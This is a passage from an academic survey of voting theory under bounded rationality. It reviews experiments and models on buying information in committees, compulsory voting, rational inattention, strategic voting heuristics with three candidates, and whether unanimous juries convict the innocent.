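*Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which 266 students in Mexico City, in committees of three or seven, decided which of two jars a computer had chosen. Each session lasted 25 rounds. In each round, students could buy a signal that was right two thirds of the time. Each student privately learned their own price, which was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100 points, then chose whether to buy the signal and whether to vote or abstain. A correct decision earned each member 1,000 points, worth 8 pesos or about 67 US cents. Some committees used majority rule, while others chose one fixed jar unless every vote cast was for the other.

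Under majority rule, students should buy a signal if it is cheap enough and otherwise abstain. Unanimity has several equilibria, and uninformed students may either abstain or vote against the favoured jar. The table gives the predicted percentages, followed by the observed ones.

| | 3 members, majority | 7 members, majority | 3 members, unanimity | 7 members, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a signal | 56 / 33 | 39 / 33 | 44–46 / 27 | 22–25 / 27 |
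| Abstained when uninformed | 100 / 24 | 100 / 39 | varies / 37 | varies / 45 |
| Group correct | 67 / 60 | 71 / 63 | 63–64 / 56 | 63–64 / 56 |

Students bought more information under majority rule than under unanimity, as predicted, and under majority rule those who bought a signal nearly always followed it. But committee size did not affect how much they bought, although the theory predicted a large effect. Most uninformed students voted, which the swing voter's curse should have discouraged. Elbittar and colleagues suggest that the curse was harder to see than in the earlier swing voter experiments, because signals were inconclusive and nobody knew whether the others had bought one.

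Voting without information did more harm in the larger committees. If students had bought signals at the observed rate but abstained when they had none, committees of seven under majority rule would have been right about 69 percent of the time instead of 63. Committees of three would have been right about 62 percent of the time instead of 60, and most of their shortfall came from buying too few signals.

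None of the models described above fits these choices well. Fully cursed voters in a committee of three would have bought signals about 76 percent of the time, because they don't realise that others may already be informed. A QRE with enough noise to explain the uninformed votes would also predict that informed students sometimes vote against their signals. Elbittar and colleagues instead propose that some people trust their hunches about the jar. They classify 40 percent of the students as this type, and 56 percent as unbiased. Hunch voters do save on information, but only because they trust a worthless guess about a random draw.

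Saving on thought could still explain part of this, because the losses were tiny. Given how the other students in committees of three behaved under majority rule, voting on a hunch instead of abstaining cost a student about 9 points a round, less than one US cent. A student who never bought a signal and always voted on a hunch gave up about 7.5 pesos over the session, out of average earnings of 133. The experimenters set the price of a signal but did not control how much effort it took to work out the best strategy. Repeating the experiment with stakes a hundred times higher would help test this explanation. If hunch voting remained as common, saving on thought would be a poor explanation for it.

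People sometimes buy too much information rather than too little. In *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues found that laboratory subjects collected too much information when they had to fix the amount in advance. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017) found that subjects bought about as much precise information as predicted but too much noisy information. A model in which voters only dislike effort can't explain both patterns.

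### Does compulsory voting make people learn more?

Meyer and Rentschler, in *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, study voters with different political preferences who can pay to learn which candidate is on their side. They predict that compulsory voting encourages learning if information is cheap compared with voting, and discourages it if information is expensive.

Compulsory voting has two opposing effects on whether people buy information. It encourages buying because someone who must vote anyway pays extra only for the information, while someone who may stay home pays for the information and the trip to the polls. It also discourages buying because it brings in uninformed people who vote at random, which makes each informed vote less likely to matter. In a simplified version of their model with three voters, compulsion raises the share of people who buy information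 when it is cheap and lowers it when it is expensive. Suppose that voting costs \$5 and that the value of getting the preferred candidate is spread evenly between \$0 and \$100 across voters. If information costs \$2, 92 percent of people buy it under compulsory voting and 74 percent under voluntary voting. If it costs \$20, 20 percent buy it under compulsory voting and 32 percent under voluntary voting.

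In their experiment, some subjects had to vote and others could abstain, and every subject faced both a low and a medium price for information. At the low price, subjects who had to vote bought more information, as predicted. At the medium price, those who could abstain were predicted to buy more, but the difference was not significant. As in Mexico City, uninformed subjects voted when they could have abstained, even though voting here cost them money. These extra votes made informed votes less valuable.

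Meyer and Rentschler then fitted a quantal response equilibrium, which allowed for such mistakes and predicted that the reversal would appear at a higher price. They ran a second series of sessions at that price, and the reversal appeared. They call this result suggestive. It is better evidence than a good fit to existing data because they made the prediction before running the sessions. It also suggests that deliberation costs and random errors jointly affect voting, since the cost model alone put the reversal at too low a price.

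### Attention as a cost

In the models described so far, voters acquire signals of a fixed type. Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, which he developed from the late 1990s, lets people choose what to notice. All the evidence may be available, but taking it in is costly. The cost is usually $\kappa$ times the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all possibilities are equally likely.

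Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that people with this cost choose option $i$ with probability

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{P_i\,e^{v_i/\kappa}}{\sum_j P_j\,e^{v_j/\kappa}},$$

where $v_i$ is the option's true payoff and $P_i$ is how often the person chooses it on average over all the situations they might face. If the options look the same beforehand, the $P_i$ are equal and cancel, which leaves the logit formula with $\lambda = 1/\kappa$. The random errors of QRE then have a concrete cause. Voters choose the wrong option because they have sensibly not looked closely enough to tell which one is right. With control costs, which lead to the same formula, the voter knows the right option and economises on the care needed to choose it.

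The two theories make different predictions when one option is more likely to be correct beforehand. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 80 percent and voting correctly instead of incorrectly is worth $\kappa$ to a juror. A rationally inattentive juror doesn't study the case and always votes to convict. A juror in a logit QRE with $\lambda = 1/\kappa$ and no further evidence would vote to acquit about 35 percent of the time. An experimenter could therefore tell the theories apart by making one option more likely to be correct at the start.

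With entropy costs, the cost of being right with probability $1/2+x$ is about $2\kappa x^2$ near $x = 0$, which is Martinelli's middle case with an exponent of 2. As a rationally inattentive electorate grows, its probability of being right therefore approaches a limit strictly between $1/2$ and 1. This limit is $\Phi(k)$, where $k/\varphi(k) = r/\kappa$. If $\kappa$ equals $r$, a huge electorate is right 65 percent of the time, while one person deciding alone would pay enough attention to be right 73 percent of the time. If $\kappa$ is a tenth of $r$, the electorate is right 92 percent of the time and the lone decider almost always. With these costs, giving the decision to more people makes it less accurate, because the loss of attention outweighs the gain from numbers.

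### The cost of working out the best vote

A voter may have all the evidence and still find the best strategy hard to compute. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed in 2010 that players choose programs instead of actions, and that payoffs depend on the resources a program uses, such as time or memory. An equilibrium is then a set of programs in which no player gains by switching to another program, taking into account any change in the resources used.

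Even a tiny cost of randomising eliminates the symmetric equilibrium of the unanimous jury of three, because jurors with innocent signals are indifferent between the two votes and so would stop mixing. If making one's vote depend on the evidence also has a small cost, there is an equilibrium in which one juror follows their signal and the other two always vote to convict. The jury is then right 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the 68 percent of the symmetric equilibrium. If a second juror also followed their signal, accuracy would still be 70 percent, so neither of the other two has a reason to start. If the active juror stopped, accuracy would fall to 50 percent. The jurors must somehow settle which of them will follow their signal.

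Some games lose all their equilibria in this way. Halpern and Pass give the example of rock-paper-scissors in which randomising lowers a player's payoff. Neither player will then randomise, and any predictable choice loses to some other choice.

Every theory in which people choose how much to think faces a regress. Working out the best amount of deliberation is a hard problem, and so is working out how long to spend on it. John Conlisk discussed this regress in a 1996 survey of bounded rationality. In practice modellers assume that people weigh up the cost of thinking without effort. Such a theory might still describe people who have learned from experience which decisions deserve care, but it can't describe them as calculating how much thought each one deserves.

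Computer scientists have also studied how hard it is for voters to work out whether they would gain by misreporting their preferences in elections with several candidates. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick found a voting rule under which counting the votes is easy but finding an insincere ballot that elects a preferred candidate is NP-hard, so no known method is always quick. Bartholdi and James Orlin showed in 1991 that the same is true of the single transferable vote, used in Ireland and Australia, which eliminates weak candidates one at a time and passes their votes to the next choice on each ballot. The difficulty of the calculation might therefore discourage voters from misreporting their preferences.

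Many other rules have no such protection. Under plurality or the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, a voter who knows the other ballots can use a simple procedure. They put the candidate they want to elect in first place, then fill each lower place with any candidate who could stand there without overtaking that one.

Where finding a successful insincere ballot is hard, it is hard only in the worst case and as the number of candidates grows. With five candidates there are 120 complete rankings, and a computer can try them all. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm argued in 2006 that no reasonable rule is likely to be hard to manipulate in most elections. Toby Walsh tested the single transferable vote in 2010 on a wide range of elections and found that a program could almost always find a successful insincere ballot quickly, or show that none existed.

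These results also assume that the voter knows how everyone else will vote. In a real election, that information is usually harder to get than the computing power, and a program that finds the best ballot is of little use to a voter who can't forecast the order of elimination.

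## The view that voters follow rules of thumb

Theories of deliberation costs still treat voters as optimisers, who think until more thought isn't worth the effort. Other theorists start from a rule that voters might actually follow, such as voting for whichever of the two front-runners they prefer, and work out what happens when everyone follows it. They don't require the rule to be the best one available.

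Elections with three or more candidates are the natural place to try this approach. Under plurality, the main strategic question is whether to desert a favourite who seems unlikely to win. Nash equilibrium gives almost no guidance, because everybody voting for the candidate they all like least can be an equilibrium, as in the earlier example with five voters. Roger Myerson and Robert Weber narrowed the possibilities in 1993 by having voters estimate the chance of each possible tie. In *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014), Meir, Lev and Rosenschein objected that people are bad at estimating probabilities, and that Myerson and Weber proved an equilibrium exists without showing how voters would find it.

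The running example is a poll of 100 voters in which 45 support A, 40 support B and 15 support C. The supporters of A and B all rank C second, while 11 of C's supporters prefer B to A and 4 prefer A to B. C is last in the poll but would beat A by 55 to 45 and B by 60 to 40 in two-way races. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins. If C's supporters all vote for their second choice instead, B beats A by 51 to 49.

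### A few steps of reasoning

In level-k models, a voter at level 0 follows a simple habit, and a voter at each higher level makes the best response to the level just below. Suppose level 0 votes sincerely. If a level-1 voter treats the other votes as random draws in the poll's proportions, A and B tie about 4 percent of the time, and C ties for the lead thousands of times less often. C's supporters therefore switch to B, who wins by 51 to 49. Level-2 voters expect this result and have no reason to vote differently, so the reasoning reaches an equilibrium after one step. In other cases it may never reach one, because each voter assumes that everyone else thinks exactly one step less.

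In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong, people expect others to be a mixture of all the levels below their own. If people think an average of 1.5 steps ahead, which fitted many games, 22 percent of them are at level 0. C then keeps about 3 votes, and B and A nearly tie, at about 48.5 and 48.1 on average. B wins only if more than five in seven of C's supporters think at least one step ahead, so the forecast depends heavily on how many people don't think ahead at all.

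If the modeller assumes that level-0 voters choose at random, level-1 voters consider every tie equally likely and vote sincerely, and only level-2 voters abandon C. Abandoning C can therefore be evidence of one step of reasoning or two, depending on the assumption about level 0.

### Treating a small sample as the electorate

In Osborne and Rubinstein's *Sampling equilibrium, with an application to strategic voting* (2003), each voter learns how a few acquaintances are voting, instead of seeing a poll, and assumes the whole electorate is voting in the same proportions. With a sample of two, a voter abandons their favourite only if the sample contains one vote for each of the other two candidates, and then votes for whichever of those two they prefer. In a sampling equilibrium, the resulting votes have the same distribution as the votes from which people sampled.

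In the example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the candidates' shares of the vote. A supporter of A deserts to C after sampling one vote for B and one for C, which happens with probability $2bc$. The shares must satisfy

$$a = 0.45(1-2bc)+0.04(2ab),$$
$$b = 0.40(1-2ac)+0.11(2ab),$$
$$c = 0.15(1-2ab)+0.45(2bc)+0.40(2ac).$$

In the solution, A gets about 37 percent of the vote, B 34 and C 28. C loses about 4 of the 15 original supporters but gains about 17 from A and B, because many of their supporters happen to sample a race between C and the candidate they like least. All the other rules below leave C with 15 votes or fewer.

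Osborne and Rubinstein prove that a sampling equilibrium always exists, though they don't study whether voters would reach it. In this example, if voters repeatedly sampled one another and revised, the shares would settle within a tenth of a percentage point in about ten rounds. They also ask when a compromise candidate can win. If the candidate's own supporters never desert and the rest of the electorate is evenly split, the candidate needs more than one seventh of the electorate as supporters. If the supporters may desert too, the threshold rises to a fifth. (Osborne and Rubinstein apply the same idea to the decision whether to vote.)

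### Dropping a candidate who can't win

In the local dominance model of Meir and colleagues, voters consider every result close to the poll, without attaching probabilities. They switch from C to B only if, across these results, voting for B never leads to a worse winner than voting for C and leads to a better one at least once.

Suppose C's supporters think each candidate's score could be off by up to 10 votes. C would get at most 25 votes and can't win, but A and B might tie, so all 15 switch to B, who wins 51 to 49. If ties go to A, voters who allow for an error of less than 3 votes stay with C because they are sure A will win. Those who allow for an error of more than 15 also stay, because C might still win. Strategic voting is therefore most common among voters who are moderately unsure of the poll.

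If $n$ voters choosing among $m$ candidates all allow for the same error, start with sincere votes and revise them one at a time, they reach an equilibrium after at most $n(m-1)$ changes, or 200 in this example. Candidates who fall out of contention never come back, so nobody has a reason to undo a switch. Meir and colleagues also simulated 108 kinds of artificial electorate. At the level of uncertainty that produced the most strategic voting, more than 75 percent of voters ended up voting for one of two candidates. This agrees with Duverger's law, the observation that plurality elections tend to become two-candidate races.

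Meir (2015) later proved, in *Plurality Voting Under Uncertainty*, that an equilibrium still exists when voters differ in how unsure they are and may move at the same time. Kavner, Meir and colleagues found that voters who decide several issues at once may never stop changing their votes. Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, let voters give more weight to results nearer the poll. Voters who are cautious enough still settle, but those who count every nearby result equally, and switch whenever that would help in more cases than it would hurt, may not. In an example with ten voters and four candidates, two voters switch back and forth forever.

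### Revising one vote at a time

Iterative voting is the special case in which voters know the current count exactly. Voters may change their votes one at a time if doing so improves the result for them, as in an online poll that stays open. If the sincere votes split 45, 40 and 15, nobody can improve the result by switching, so the votes stay the same and A wins.

In a closer race, some voters can change the winner by switching. Suppose that A has 45 votes, B has 44 and C has 11, that 7 of C's supporters prefer B to A and 4 prefer A to B, and that B wins ties. One of the 7 switches to B, which elects B. One of the 4 then switches to A, which elects A. The two groups keep alternating until all 4 have switched to A and a fifth voter has switched to B, so B wins a tie at 49 votes each. The last two supporters of C prefer B to A, so they have no reason to switch.

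In *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016) proved that voters with one vote each always stop changing their votes if ties are broken in a fixed order and people switch only to a candidate who wins as a result. Without that restriction on switching, two voters can keep changing their votes forever. Suppose that A has one fixed vote and wins all ties, that the first voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, and that the second ranks them C, B, A. At the start the first votes for B and the second for C, so A wins a three-way tie. The second voter moves to B, which elects B. The first voter moves from B to C, which restores the tie and elects A. The second returns to C, which elects C, and the first returns to B, which restores the starting position. If the first voter had moved from B to A instead of C, the process would have stopped.

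In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) had all voters respond to the same poll at once. Each voter thinks any other vote has a tiny chance of changing. If voters start out sincere and the top two candidates both lead all the others by at least four votes, then after one revision everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer, and nobody changes their vote again. The poll of 45, 40 and 15 becomes 49, 51 and 0. Near-ties can produce endless cycles, some of which change the winner, even with three candidates. If voters' preferences are random, the chance of such a near-tie shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters.

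For voters with these beliefs, each round of revision is the same calculation as adding one level of level-k reasoning, starting from sincere votes. The cycles therefore also show that thinking more steps ahead does not always lead to an equilibrium.

| Rule | Votes for A, B, C in the example | Equilibrium | What the voter must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, from level 1 up | 49, 51, 0 | Not assumed; levels can cycle | The poll; from level 2, other people's second choices |
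| Sampling two people | 37, 34, 28 | Always exists; convergence unproven | Two other people's votes |
| Local dominance, error of 10 | 49, 51, 0 | Exists; voters reach it from sincere votes | The poll and how wrong it might be |
| Iterative voting | 45, 40, 15 | Exists; voters reach it by switching only to new winners | The exact current count |

### Which rules people follow

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, used a level-k model to analyse an experiment on three voting systems. People chose the best response more often under plurality than under the other two systems. They also voted sincerely more often, which is possible because a sincere vote can be the best response. Under the Borda count, they moved furthest from sincere voting but did not find the best response. The results for approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like,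 fell in between.

*Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* finds that rational choice theory predicted individual votes well in one-round and approval elections but poorly in two-round elections, where the calculation is harder and people used simple heuristics or voted sincerely. Voters also seem to keep some habits where they aren't needed. In *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, people concentrated their votes on a few candidates about as much under a runoff as under plurality, although sincere voting was an equilibrium under the runoff.

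Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, compared several rules. They collected more than 14,000 votes online from 520 people, who played up to 36 rounds each. In each round, a participant received preferences over three candidates and saw a poll, and a computer drew the other votes at random in the poll's proportions. Most participants earned 10 cents if their favourite won, 5 cents for their second choice and nothing for their third. The researchers also used data from two earlier experiments. They fitted each rule to nine tenths of each person's rounds and used it to predict that person's votes in the rest.

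The competing rules included the following:

- local dominance;
- a version of it in which voters who are sure of the winner vote for that candidate;
- a rule of choosing the favourite among the top few in the poll;
- the "calculus of voting", in which people maximise their expected payoff given the chances of each tie.

The researchers added a rule of their own, in which voters judge each candidate separately, without thinking about ties. A voter chooses the candidate with the highest score

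$$u^{\alpha}\,A^{2-\alpha},\qquad A=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan\!\big(\beta(s-\tfrac1m)\big),$$

where $u$ is the payoff if the candidate wins (plus a tiny constant), $s$ is the candidate's share in the poll and $m$ is the number of candidates. $A$, or attainability, is a rough substitute for the chance of winning. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0, for someone who always backs the leader, to 2, for someone who always votes sincerely.

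In the poll of 45, 40 and 15, suppose a supporter of C prefers B to A and has $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$. C scores 10 × 0.26 = 2.6 and B scores 5 × 0.60 = 3.0, so this voter switches to B. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the same voter stays with C.

This rule made the fewest errors in all four data sets, although its lead over a simpler version was not statistically significant in one of them. Local dominance with the preference for a sure winner came second. Plain local dominance and the calculus of voting were far behind, mainly because they don't predict votes for a leader whom the voter dislikes. Participants cast such votes even though doing so could never earn them money.

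The winning rule was still often wrong in the case that mattered most. Its error rate was between 5 and 11 percent when the participant's favourite led the poll, but between 36 and 47 percent when the favourite was last and the least-liked candidate led, which is the position of most of C's supporters. Some people were also close to unpredictable. The error rate was nearly 50 percent for those who voted more than twice for a candidate who was both less popular and less liked than another, compared with under 18 percent for those who never did.

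No single rule was the best predictor for every participant. With ties counted as shared, the new rule predicted best for 129 participants, and choosing the favourite among the top few predicted best for 120. *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting* found at least three groups, two of which did not vote strategically at all. Members of the third and largest group usually abandoned their favourite when this clearly improved their immediate payoff.

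There is less evidence from real electorates, but it points the same way. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) compares the party that French participants ranked first with the one they meant to vote for. Most of those who moved to a larger party had a favourite that was too small to pass the threshold for winning seats. A smaller group moved to a party with fewer votes than their favourite, which picking the best of the front-runners can't explain. Some of these voters may have wanted to help a small allied party pass the threshold.

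*PoliticalSim* (2026) tests language models as voters. When the researchers withheld the poll from agents running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the votes spread out as if about four candidates had shared them equally. Other changes to the instructions, such as removing the statement about likely winners, made little difference. This suggests the model was following the crowd in the poll, but the result is weak evidence about how people vote.

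### Voters who see only their friends

Tsang and Larson, in *The Echo Chamber*, modelled voters who see only the votes of their neighbours in a social network, infer the likely result and maximise their expected payoff. The calculation becomes very large in a big electorate. With five candidates, 499 other votes can be divided among them in about 2.6 billion ways, and the voter must go through all those in which one more vote would change the winner.

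Tsang, Salehi-Abari and Larson (2018), in *Boundedly Rational Voters in Large(r) Networks*, tested shortcuts for choosing a vote. Voters might consider only the leading candidates, compare candidates in pairs, imagine a sample of possible ties, or use a formula that treats each candidate's votes as independent. In simulations with five candidates, 500 voters and 25 observed neighbours, all but one of the shortcuts produced the same vote as the full calculation about 88 to 90 percent of the time. The best were up to a hundred times faster. The shortcuts disagreed with the full calculation most often when it was close to switching from one candidate to another, so many of these mistakes probably do the voter little harm.

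The shortcuts can still lead to different conclusions about an election. Tsang and colleagues tested whether third-placed candidates keep more support in small districts than in large ones. The candidates did so in two of the four kinds of network when voters sampled possible ties, but in only one when voters used the independence formula, although the two shortcuts agreed with the full calculation about equally often. A rule that predicts most individual votes correctly may therefore be a poor guide to the overall result.

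### Are there too many rules?

A theorist with enough rules of thumb to choose from can explain almost any result, and a small change in a rule can greatly change the prediction. In Osborne and Rubinstein's model, a compromise candidate with no supporters gets no votes. If voters instead abandon their favourite only when that candidate is the least popular in their sample, there is an equilibrium in which the compromise candidate gets a third of the vote.

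Putting the rules into one framework makes them easier to compare. *Heuristic Voting as Ordinal Dominance Strategies* (2018) treats familiar heuristics as choices that avoid dominated votes, and Surugue and Destercke show that local dominance and Myerson and Weber's model are special cases of their own framework. But a broader framework can fit more behaviour, which makes the problem worse unless something limits it. Surugue and Destercke acknowledge that they need to keep the number of parameters small and estimate them from real elections.

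Out-of-sample prediction limits the advantage a rule gets from being flexible. A flexible rule can match the votes used to fit it, but if it does so by fitting noise, it will predict new votes badly. Fairstein and colleagues saw this in their own predictions, which were much worse for people who had played only a few rounds. Their rule has two parameters per person, one more than local dominance, and the extra parameter could as easily have made predictions worse as better. They also compared their rule with a random forest, a machine-learning method, which they gave far more information about each round and trained on all the participants. The forest did not do consistently better, and it did much worse when trained on only one person's votes.

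These results don't settle whether rules of thumb explain voting better than the equilibrium theories do. Fairstein and colleagues left out quantal response equilibrium because it predicts how often people choose each option, not which option a particular person will choose next. They suggest combining consistent personal rules with random errors.

The predictions were also for the same people in the same kind of three-candidate game. A harder test would estimate each person's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from polls with three candidates and use them to predict that person's votes among five. If these predictions failed, the parameters would describe behaviour in one experiment rather than a rule that people follow across elections.

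## Whether unanimity convicts the innocent

Theories of voting differ on how often a jury of six that must be unanimous to convict will convict an innocent defendant. In the earlier example, the rate is 19 percent in the exact equilibrium, higher than for a jury of three, but less than 0.1 percent if jurors are fully cursed.

Court records can't settle whether unanimity convicts the innocent. As Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) point out, the models' predictions depend on exact parameters that nobody can observe in a real trial, and juries vote in private. The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

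### The Caltech experiment

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), ran four sessions with twelve Caltech students each, two using juries of three and two using juries of six. A red jar held seven red balls and three blue, and a blue jar held the reverse. One colour stood for guilt. A jar was picked at random for each jury, every juror privately drew a ball from it and put it back, and the jury then voted on which jar it had. Each juror earned 50 cents if the jury was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, and the juries were reshuffled after every round.

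Some juries decided by majority, which for six jurors meant four votes to convict, and others needed unanimity. In some rounds the jurors held a straw poll before the real vote. In the rounds without one, each student voted 15 times under each rule, giving 120 verdicts per rule for juries of three and 60 for juries of six.

The clearest sign of strategic voting is a juror who votes to convict despite an innocent signal. Under unanimity, students with innocent signals did this 36 percent of the time in juries of three and 48 percent in juries of six. The exact equilibrium predicts 31 and 65 percent, so the rate rose with jury size as predicted, but only by about a third as much.

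Contrary to the prediction, the larger juries convicted innocent defendants less often. Juries of three convicted 12 of 63 innocent defendants (19 percent), and juries of six convicted 1 of 34 (3 percent). A rate based on one conviction is imprecise. But if the true rate for juries of six were the predicted 19 percent, a result this low would occur less than one time in a hundred, assuming the verdicts are independent.

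The voting rates also suggest that the low figure was not mainly luck. In the exact equilibrium, each of the six jurors votes to convict an innocent defendant 76 percent of the time. At the students' actual voting rates, the figure was 61 percent, so the chance of six such votes is 0.606⁶, or 5 percent. Because conviction takes six votes, a modest gap in individual behaviour becomes a large one in the verdicts. In the compulsory voting experiment, by contrast, large errors about individual votes would barely have changed the forecast for the group.

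Majority juries of six convicted the innocent in about 30 percent of cases, compared with a predicted 7 percent. So unanimity did protect innocent defendants in the laboratory, but the unanimous juries of six also acquitted 73 percent of the guilty. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent defendants, they would have been right 62 percent of the time, which is less often than one juror following one signal.

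Ali and colleagues repeated the unanimity treatments at UCLA with committees that kept the same members for 30 decisions. Signals were right two thirds of the time, and the gap in pay between a right and a wrong verdict was 90 cents instead of 45. Students with innocent signals voted to convict 35 percent of the time in committees of three and 52 percent in committees of six, almost the same as at Caltech. Committees of three convicted about 6 percent of 108 innocent defendants, and committees of six convicted about 1 percent of 97. The exact equilibrium implies 16 and 21 percent.

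These wrongful convictions are rarer than the average voting rates imply. If members voted alike and independently, the rates would be about 16 and 8 percent. Members who stay together may have settled into different roles. If three of the six always vote to convict and the other three always follow their signals, jurors with innocent signals still vote to convict half the time on average, but the committee convicts an innocent defendant only 4 percent of the time. If all six instead toss a coin whenever they hold an innocent signal, it does so 9 percent of the time. Ali and colleagues doubt that permanent committees reached a different equilibrium because their average behaviour was so similar, but averages can hide such specialisation.

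### Why small errors stop convictions

Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain the results with quantal response equilibrium, and they prove a theorem that makes the contrast with exact equilibrium as stark as possible. Count a right verdict as worth 1 to each juror and a wrong one as worth 0. In the logit form, a juror whose expected payoffs from voting to convict and to acquit are $\pi_C$ and $\pi_A$ votes to acquit with probability

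$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(\pi_C-\pi_A)}}>\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}.$$

The inequality holds because no vote can raise a juror's expected payoff by as much as 1. It holds for either signal and whatever the other jurors do. Given the truth about the defendant, the $n$ votes are independent, and a conviction needs all of them, so

$$\Pr(\text{convict})<\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}\right)^{n}=\frac{1}{(1+e^{-\lambda})^{n}}.$$

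For any fixed $\lambda$, the right side goes to zero as the jury grows. With $\lambda = 3$, each juror acquits at least 4.7 percent of the time. A twelve-member jury therefore convicts at most 56 percent of the time, and a hundred-member jury less than 1 percent of the time, even if every juror has seen overwhelming evidence of guilt. This proof doesn't apply to majority rule, because no single juror has a veto.

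In the exact equilibrium, by contrast, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant rises towards 0.23 as the jury grows. Both results are correct, but the exact equilibrium removes errors before enlarging the jury, while the theorem enlarges the jury with some errors remaining. Since real jurors make errors, the exact result is a poor guide to very large unanimous juries.

The proof uses very little of QRE. The same conclusion holds in any model, including noisy Nash, where each juror has some fixed minimum chance of voting to acquit. We also learn little from the theorem about six fairly careful jurors, because with $\lambda = 12$, which roughly fits the Caltech votes, each juror's minimum chance of voting to acquit is about six in a million.

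In small juries, errors matter through their effect on the other jurors' incentives. When some jurors vote to acquit by mistake, the others are less likely to all vote to convict, so each vote is less likely to be decisive, and under the logit formula everyone then votes less carefully. This table compares, in percent, the exact equilibrium, a logit QRE with $\lambda = 12$ and the Caltech results under unanimity.

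| | 3 jurors: exact | 3 jurors: QRE | 3 jurors: observed | 6 jurors: exact | 6 jurors: QRE | 6 jurors: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to convict on a guilty signal | 100 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 90 |
| Votes to convict on an innocent signal | 31 | 40 | 36 | 65 | 55 | 48 |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 14 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| Guilty defendants convicted | 50 | 53 | 47 | 52 | 29 | 27 |

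With a single value of $\lambda$, QRE predicts that wrongful convictions fall as the jury grows, and it comes close to the rate at which juries convicted the guilty. With the same $\lambda$, it predicts that a majority jury of six convicts an innocent defendant 23 percent of the time, so it also predicts that unanimity protects the innocent better than majority rule. These results strongly support including errors, although they depend partly on $\lambda = 12$ suiting these particular data.

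For juries of six, the unanimity game has more than one QRE at $\lambda = 12$, and the table shows the one closest to exact equilibrium. In another, jurors vote to convict 57 percent of the time with guilty signals and 47 percent with innocent ones, and almost nobody is convicted. Each juror votes nearly at random because the others do. The students were clearly not in that equilibrium, but QRE alone doesn't explain why.

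In a jury of twelve with the same $\lambda$, jurors vote nearly at random in the only QRE in which they behave alike, and the jury convicts fewer than one defendant in a thousand. Real juries of twelve convict routinely, but they are not a fair test because they talk, vote repeatedly, and presumably care more about the verdict than students in an experiment care about 45 cents. A fair test would use laboratory juries of twelve. If they convicted guilty defendants a fifth of the time, one value of $\lambda$ could not explain juries of both sizes.

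*QRE vs Nash equilibrium* simulates juries with increasing noise and with one kind of wrong verdict treated as worse than the other. Cates concluded that QRE represents jury voting more accurately in cases where Nash equilibrium produces wrongful convictions. Simulations can show what the theory implies for other parameters, but the evidence for it still comes from the experiments.

The theorem depends on voters making errors when they choose how to vote. In Spiegler and Waizmann's reform game, the errors are in what voters learn from data, so nothing guarantees a minimum rate of no votes.

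### How the rival models fit

Guarnaschelli and colleagues also fitted noisy Nash to the votes. QRE fit better in juries of six, but the two models fit about equally well in juries of three. This may be because noisy Nash comes close to the observed voting rates in juries of three. If jurors vote at random one time in ten, it predicts that they vote to convict 95 percent of the time on a guilty signal and 33 percent on an innocent one, compared with the observed 95 and 36 percent.

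In juries of six, jurors with guilty signals voted to convict 90 percent of the time. A model with random errors matches this if jurors vote at random one time in five, but it then predicts that jurors with innocent signals vote to convict 62 percent of the time, compared with the observed 48 percent. More random voting can't close the gap, because it can lower the 65 percent predicted without noise no further than 50 percent. QRE can get closer because it assumes that each juror allows for the others' errors, which make the others' votes to convict weaker evidence of guilt.

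Eyster and Rabin used the same data to estimate $\chi$, the degree of cursedness. Their estimate for juries of six is 0.32, the value that would leave a juror with an innocent signal indifferent between convicting and acquitting, given how the other students voted. When such a juror's vote was pivotal, the defendant was guilty with probability 0.59, so the best vote was to convict. More than half of these jurors voted to acquit, which is the mistake that cursed equilibrium predicts.

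For juries of three the estimate is −0.17, which is outside the permitted range. The probability of guilt in these juries was only 0.47, so even a juror who fully understood what the other votes revealed should have voted to acquit. A juror who neglected those votes had even more reason to acquit, yet 36 percent voted to convict. Eyster and Rabin conclude that these data alone give little support for cursedness, though they count the results from larger juries as evidence for it.

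The estimates are also hard to interpret. If we assume jurors are indifferent, a 48 percent conviction rate implies that they thought the evidence was balanced. But some may have been certain they should convict, others certain they should acquit, and others careless.

Eyster and Rabin's more pointed finding concerns QRE, in which people should make an error less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. They calculated how much a wrong vote lowered the chance of a right verdict, given how the other students voted. The table gives their figures in percentage points and percent, with the error rate that the logit formula implies for those reductions when $\lambda = 12$.

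| Juror's situation | Better vote | Cost of a wrong vote | Wrong votes observed | Logit, λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty signal, all juries | Convict | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Innocent signal, majority rule | Acquit | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Innocent signal, unanimous jury of six | Convict | 3 | 52 | 41 |
| Innocent signal, unanimous jury of three | Acquit | 2 | 36 | 44 |

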